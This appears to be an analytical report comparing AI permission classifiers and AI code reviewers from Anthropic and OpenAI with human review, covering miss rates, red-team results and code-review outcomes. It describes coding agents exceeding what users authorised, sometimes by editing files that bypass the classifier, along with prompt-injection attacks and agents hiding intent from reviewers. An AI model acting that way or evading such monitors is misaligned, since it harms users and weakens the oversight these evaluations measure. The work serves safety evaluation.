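The tasks differed too much for this table to rank the prompts or the people, but it shows that 13.6% is not a general measure of how well people catch dangerous actions. The classifier's miss rates of 11% on planted commands and 17% on real overreach are lower than any figure in the table, so it might well also beat people who are given better prompts. Anthropic would have to test both on the same cases to find out.

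In the announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on), which is consistent with the warning from March. Its evidence gives no reason to drop that advice, because Anthropic never tested the careful reviewers such work requires.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, but noted that its published data covers only Claude Code. Those results may not apply to the other apps, since a reviewer that is good at spotting a command that deletes a database may be worse at judging whether an agent should send someone's medical history to an airline.

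### Sessions people chose to approve themselves

Anthropic's second comparison with manual approval used flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was more common in these sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The stakes were real, which makes up for the experiment's biggest weakness, but the sessions weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode.

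Auto mode was still optional then, and Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves. Users who followed that advice would have approved changes to live databases manually and left safer work to auto mode. Manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers, because mistakes in that work could do more damage. Comparing sessions on the same kinds of system would reduce this problem, and randomly assigning sessions to manual review or auto mode would remove it.

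A person also didn't always approve the harmful action in manual approval mode, because users' standing permissions let many commands run without a prompt. This matters when comparing people's judgment with the classifier's, but not when comparing how safe the modes are as people actually use them.

The model that graded the sessions also scored how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which could favour auto mode. When the classifier missed real overreach, it had usually treated the action as authorised when the user hadn't consented to it. A grader that made the same mistake would leave the resulting harm out of the 2.4%. People could check for this by grading a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each session used.

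### Tests by outside attackers

Anthropic also hired two outside companies to attack auto mode. Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

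The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. The more prominent figures, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, also include the shared attacks. If the old version missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, the new version missed about 8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The difference is small, but Anthropic should have published the held-out figure.

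In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720 attacks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) when Codex had full access to the machine, and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) when it ran in a sandbox with Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer. Together, the sandbox and Auto-review cut successful attacks by roughly two-thirds. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the current figure may be different.

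Anthropic was right to use outside testers and attacks it hadn't seen. Apollo's test shows that the classifier improved, and Trajectory Labs' test shows that the latest Claude models resist these attacks. But neither test can show that auto mode matches human reviewers, because people didn't review the same attacks.

### Ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of auto mode soon after its launch. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. They then compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with the correct answers.

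Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Auto mode did worst when the agent had to clean up old files and other leftovers, missing 93% of the overreaching actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. An edit that changes something outside the project breaks the assumption that project edits are safe because programmers can undo them.

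The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the overreaching actions and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so on these tasks a user could not tell from a block whether the agent had gone too far.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues describe their requests as "a fundamentally different workload", chosen because they were difficult, and ordinary requests are usually clearer. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. The study had no human baseline, and strangers would probably have found the requests ambiguous too. But the person who wrote a vague request usually knows what they meant, so replacing the user's judgment seems most likely to do harm on requests like these.

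### OpenAI's evidence for Auto-review

OpenAI made a more modest claim for Auto-review. In the evidence it published in April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that the system catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped" while interrupting people about 200 times less often. They didn't claim that it catches as many as people do, and they published no human baseline on dangerous cases.

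| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overreach, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% refused |
| Hard cases from a benchmark for monitoring agents | 96.1% caught |

The 99.1% comes from requests that users had approved. The 0.9% that Auto-review refused are false alarms only if users were right to approve them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of what people want. Auto-review may have been right to refuse some requests, and some of its approvals may repeat a user's mistake.

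OpenAI could learn more by running Auto-review on the requests that its users refused. The share that Auto-review also refuses would be direct evidence of how well it stops actions people want stopped. Experts would have to check the requests it approves, since users sometimes refuse harmless commands.

The figures for dangerous cases depend on which cases OpenAI counts. The reviewer's catch rate for prompt injection falls from 99.3% to 90.2% once destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the added misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They may be right, but a developer who decides after the test which misses were serious can make almost any reviewer look better. On the monitoring benchmark, the reviewer also gets credit for rejecting any action in a sequence, even if that action wasn't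 the harmful one.

OpenAI doesn't report how many cases these tests contained, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. It warns that red-teamers (people and programs that attacked the system on purpose) sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. It also warns that an agent hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

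Together, these tests make a reasonable case for using Auto-review instead of giving an agent full access. They don't show whether someone who reads every approval prompt carefully would be safer after switching.

### From approving actions to approving code

An agent that takes no dangerous action while it works may still write code with a bug that later leaks customers' data. Programmers usually guard against this through code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change (a pull request) before it joins the shared code. Both companies now use AI for much of this reading.

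OpenAI's system comments on changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

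For example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a wrong one wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 18 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 8). One with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16), so the reviewer should not post it. A possible bug that could leak medical records would be worth reporting even with a much lower chance of being right, because catching it would prevent far more harm.

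Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments are worth reading, but the figure doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The researchers also measured how many known bugs the reviewer could find. People had already found all of those bugs, so this test can't count bugs that both people and the reviewer miss.

The reviewer recovered more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex. This gap matters because the reviewer and the agent are the same model, and agents are writing a growing share of the code. The researchers report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, which is closer to what a company cares about, but they give no figure. They call the system a support tool and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

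Anthropic similarly began by leaving approval to people. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a team of agents that search each change for bugs. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may not mark every incorrect finding, and a correct one can still distract them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

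By October, Anthropic's Claude Code team had gone further, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). A classifier estimates the risk of each change and requires approval from two people, one or none. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants people to spend less time on review without increasing incidents or reverts, which remove a change after it has joined the shared code.

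Tracking reverts and incidents is better than counting comments or agreement because it measures what happens after the decision. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The share better measures a reviewer's judgment, but the total matters more to the people who have to deal with the failures.

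Other changes could also have lowered the share. The models that write the code may have improved, or programmers may have split their work into smaller pieces. The team can also fix a bad change with another change or switch off the feature, and neither counts as a revert. Osmani and colleagues' figures make it unlikely that quality collapsed when people read less of the code, but can't isolate the effect of automated review.

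Anthropic also has evidence from past failures. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The earlier review process missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be an improvement. But the estimate leaves out the bugs that people caught, and the automated checks might miss some of those.

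Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, also describes better tests. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where people must approve its comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. People later check a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward the risky ones. These tests could measure how often people and AI each miss problems in the same changes, but Clinton gives no results.

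Clinton cites Intercom, a software company that automatically approves 19% of its changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Downtime is a good measure because customers notice it, but most of Intercom's changes weren't automatically approved, and something else may have made those changes safer.

Several AI reviewers may also be less independent than several people. Clinton argues that Anthropic's narrowly focused agents don't share biases and blind spots. The programmer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, objects that the agents are all the same model. In paddo's own records, models from other companies did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them found a serious bug.

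These figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the code changed between Claude's review and the second one. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were valid. Most importantly, the comparison lacks a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs just by looking again. But Clinton offers no measurements for the opposite view, and giving agents different instructions doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes.

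Anthropic could test the tier in which no person approves changes by sending a random tenth of those changes to a human reviewer. If reviewers find few serious problems, and later reverts and incidents are about as common among the reviewed changes as among the rest, the company would have good evidence that changes in this tier don't need human review. Serious failures should be rare because the tier contains only changes that the classifier labels low-risk, so the company might need many thousands of changes to be confident.
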